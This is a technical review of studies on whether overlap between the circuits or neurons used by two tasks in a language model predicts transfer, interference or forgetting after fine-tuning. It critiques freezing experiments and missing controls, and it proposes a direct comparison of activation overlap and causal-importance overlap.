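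When two tasks overlapped by 40 to 50%, training on one could greatly improve the other, greatly harm it or barely change it, so overlap alone does not predict the effect. Tasks of the same kind overlapped more than tasks of different kinds, but only by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. All the GPT-2 Small pairs overlapped by at least 30%, although two random sets of 400 connections would share only about 1%. As with other coarse circuits, many of the shared connections are probably necessary for almost every task.

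The gains are not clear evidence of reuse either. Training GPT-2 Small on SQuAD raised its SQuAD score by 535%, so the pretrained model must have scored very low. Some of the gain on the other question dataset may come from learning what form an answer should take.

The link between overlap and damage is also less consistent than Li and colleagues suggest. They report a positive correlation for all four models, but the rank correlations calculated from their full list of pairs are about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0 for GPT-2 Small and −0.2 for Llama-2-7B. These figures count every change between different kinds of task as a loss. Li and colleagues say performance generally fell, so a few of these changes may have been gains, which would alter the figures.

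In Llama-3.2-1B, the training dataset mattered far more than the overlap. Training on reviews reduced performance on questions and translation by 53 to 99%, while training on questions or translation changed performance on other kinds of task by only 2 to 29%. The average overlap was almost the same in both groups, at 29% and 28%. A model trained to answer every prompt with a single label may stop writing longer answers, whichever connections the tasks share. Within each group, however, the rank correlation between overlap and damage was 0.5 to 0.6, so overlap did help rank the task pairs by damage when the kind of training was the same.

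These overlaps cannot forecast reuse, because Li and colleagues scored the connections in the fine-tuned models. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap was 45% for training on Yelp and testing on SST-2, but 37% for the reverse. Two fixed lists of 400 connections would have the same overlap in both directions, so the lists must have depended on the training. Fine-tuning may also have created some of the overlap. If training on reviews makes the model process every prompt like a review, the important connections for translation could start to resemble those for reviews while the translations get worse.

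### Freezing the shared components

To test whether the shared components caused the damage, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model. They tried nine combinations of model (Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2-0.5B), training task and test task. In all nine, the model did 2% to 84% better on the test task than after ordinary fine-tuning.

These percentages are relative to the score after ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much of the drop in score freezing prevented. Suppose the pretrained model scores 50, ordinary fine-tuning lowers the score to 5, and fine-tuning with freezing lowers it to 9. Freezing has then improved the score by 80% but prevented only 4 points of the 45-point drop.

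Freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, which alone could reduce the damage. Li and colleagues did not report freezing the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison. Such a control can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used strings of symbols to select eight attention heads, then removed those heads while the model answered questions in ordinary English. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers.

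Li and colleagues also do not give a score for the task the model was learning in the freezing experiment. The score is needed because a model that learns less may also forget less. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, show how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

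| What they trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Freezing the MLP blocks protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones. If freezing the components shared by addition and clock times kept the model from learning clock times, the model would still be able to add, but only because it had learned little. The developer therefore has to report accuracy on clock times as well.

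### An overlap measured before training

Kaplan and colleagues also ran an experiment that does resemble a forecast. They wanted to know why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, so they invented locations and taught the model which country each was in. Some locations had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were named with random codes. In two further conditions, they replaced one or two pieces of the recombined names with pieces of random codes.

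Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on the invented names and measured how similar its last-layer activations were to those for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind and measured how far its accuracy on known facts fell from the peak.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
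| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model learned the new facts in every condition, so differences in learning do not explain the differences in forgetting. The gap in forgetting also widened as the number of new facts grew. A million facts about recombined names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while up to a million facts about random codes lowered it by at most 4.

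Similarity between activation vectors is closer to activation overlap than to causal overlap because it involves no intervention, though it doesn't measure the share of active units. In this experiment, it correctly predicted how the four conditions would rank by damage. But four conditions are few, and any property that changes steadily from codes to names, such as how many ordinary word pieces a name contains, would produce the same ranking. The experiment also covers only one type of fact, and it measures interference rather than whether the new facts used the old mechanism.

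Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of memory. Each fact pairs a key, the model's representation of the subject, with a direction that promotes the answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and k_new and k_old are the keys of the two subjects. The vectors u_y and u_new are the directions for answer y and for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way.

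Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, and the first two factors multiply to 0.5 for the answer "Greece". If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, the score for "Milan is in Greece" rises by 0.35. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises by only 0.05. Enough of these increases can raise the score for "Greece" above the score for "Italy" for Milan.

The formula also suggests that the overlap between the keys sets the size of training's effect, while the answers determine whether it helps or harms. If Bergadena were in Italy, the same overlap would strengthen the correct answer for Milan. Training on a clock question that resembles an addition problem could strengthen addition when both have the same answer, and damage it when the clock passes twelve and the answers differ.

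### Shared features with conflicting roles

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, reach a related conclusion from a model of features. In their simplified network, each feature has a direction in activation space, and a readout combines the features into an answer. The network learns task A and then task B. During training on B, the direction of feature i changes in proportion to

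(Σⱼ γⱼ Cᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where w is the readout for task B, γⱼ is how strongly that readout relies on feature j, Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j on task B, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's activation and the correct answer.

If feature i is inactive throughout task B, every Cᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero, so the feature does not change. Tasks that activate entirely different features therefore interfere least. Interference is greatest when both tasks activate a feature but require it to push the answer in opposite directions. If they require it to push in the same direction, training should change it less. Forgetting should then be highest for tasks of intermediate similarity and lower for tasks that are nearly identical or completely different.

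Masip and colleagues tested the two extremes of this account by training the simplified network on five tasks in a row. In one version, the tasks activated separate features, while in the other, every feature was active on every task but only some helped with each. The network forgot much more in the second version, and adding layers made the forgetting worse. A network with separate features can still forget, because weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, can weaken even inactive features.

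They also followed features in a small image model as it learned five pairs of image classes. The most important features for each task stayed active on the later tasks, but how well they predicted the correct class changed substantially, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell. The first two tasks used features in similar ways, and only the first task's accuracy recovered when the researchers rebuilt its original readout from the changed features. The experiment is small, and the features come from an approximation of the network, much like SAE features.

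On this account, training on task B tends to change the units that are active on B, which harms task A only if A depends on them. If A is addition and B is clock times, the units most at risk are those that are important for addition and active on clock times. Activation overlap also counts units that addition does not need, while causal overlap misses units that are active on clock times but not yet important for them.

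### Causal overlap and sums written in words

The clearest evidence that causal overlap predicts reuse comes from a comparison without fine-tuning. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

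Such low accuracies make it hard to find the units that matter. The developer would have the same problem with clock times before training. De Varda and colleagues avoided it by ignoring the correct answers. They ran each model on a sum such as "44 + 22" and on its counterpart "44 − 22", recorded its answers, and used attribution patching to find the MLP neurons that made it prefer one of its own answers to the other. The method works even if both answers are wrong, as long as they differ.

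The top 1% of neurons for digits and for English words had an average Jaccard index of 0.145. The index was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 for random sets. The models also did better on the formats with more overlap. Across the 13 models, overlap with the digit circuit correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant.

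A stronger model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap without one causing the other. Comparing individual arithmetic problems within each model avoids this confound. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. The totals were usually higher when the model answered correctly, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. They also patched the neurons' activations and confirmed that the result did not depend on the approximation in attribution patching.

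The totals predicted failure better than success. When a model hardly used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. Answers were more likely to be right when the model did use the circuit, but they were still often wrong, perhaps because it had misread a number or could not write the result in words. Only circuits found on digit problems that the model got right predicted accuracy in the other formats.

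A simpler measure, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, predicted correctness as well as the totals or better. Entropy is high when the model is uncertain. De Varda and colleagues compared the two measures on Llama-3.1-8B. In English, the totals explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the totals explained 5.3% and entropy explained 20.4%. The totals still added information that entropy lacked, and they matched or exceeded two classifiers trained on the model's activations to predict correctness.

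*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) supports the idea of a small shared core. It compares arithmetic neurons across symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between the three formats peaks at a certain circuit size and falls in larger circuits, even though chance overlap rises with size. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared than the rest, and measuring overlap on large circuits could hide the shared core.

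Both studies compare the same arithmetic in different formats, which is easier than comparing two different tasks. They also leave the developer's question open. A low overlap between digits and Italian words shows that the model does not currently solve Italian sums with its digit circuit. After training on Italian sums, the model might start using that circuit or learn to solve them with other neurons. De Varda and colleagues did not test this by training the models.

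### The comparison still to run

The studies measured different kinds of overlap, at different times, and related them to different outcomes.

| Study | What overlaps | When measured | Outcome | Fine-tuned weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Active neurons | After training a prompt for each task | Success of a borrowed prompt | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Active neurons that predict the label | After training a prompt for each task | Success of a borrowed prompt | No |
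| Li and colleagues (*Decoupling*) | Important connections | After fine-tuning | Change on another task | Yes |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Representations | Before fine-tuning | Forgetting of known facts | Yes |
| de Varda and colleagues | Important neurons | No training involved | Accuracy in another format | No |

A higher correlation in one study is therefore no reason to prefer its measure over another study's. Only Kaplan and colleagues measured overlap before changing the weights, and the outcome they measured was forgetting. The evidence supports using relevance to the task when counting active neurons, and treating high overlap as a sign that training on one task may affect the other, for better or worse, but it does not show whether activation overlap or causal-importance overlap better predicts reuse.

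Desai and Pendharkar came close to a direct comparison in one respect, because they tested two predictors on the same pairs of tasks. The predictors were how many neurons the tasks' circuits shared and how similarly the circuits worked. To measure the second, they fitted a simple map for each circuit, describing how its output moves a point around the circle that represents the weekdays, months or hours, and then compared the maps. But the outcome they measured was the effect of moving activations between tasks, with the model's weights fixed.

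The experiment by Li, Sen and colleagues would need only a few changes to test which overlap better predicts reuse. For each model, they already have 24 pairs of tasks of different kinds and 6 pairs of the same kind. They would have to compute both overlaps before fine-tuning and measure reuse afterwards. Where the pretrained model is mostly wrong, they could score units by the model's own answers, as de Varda and colleagues did. All their experiments took about 14 hours in total on a single GPU, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.
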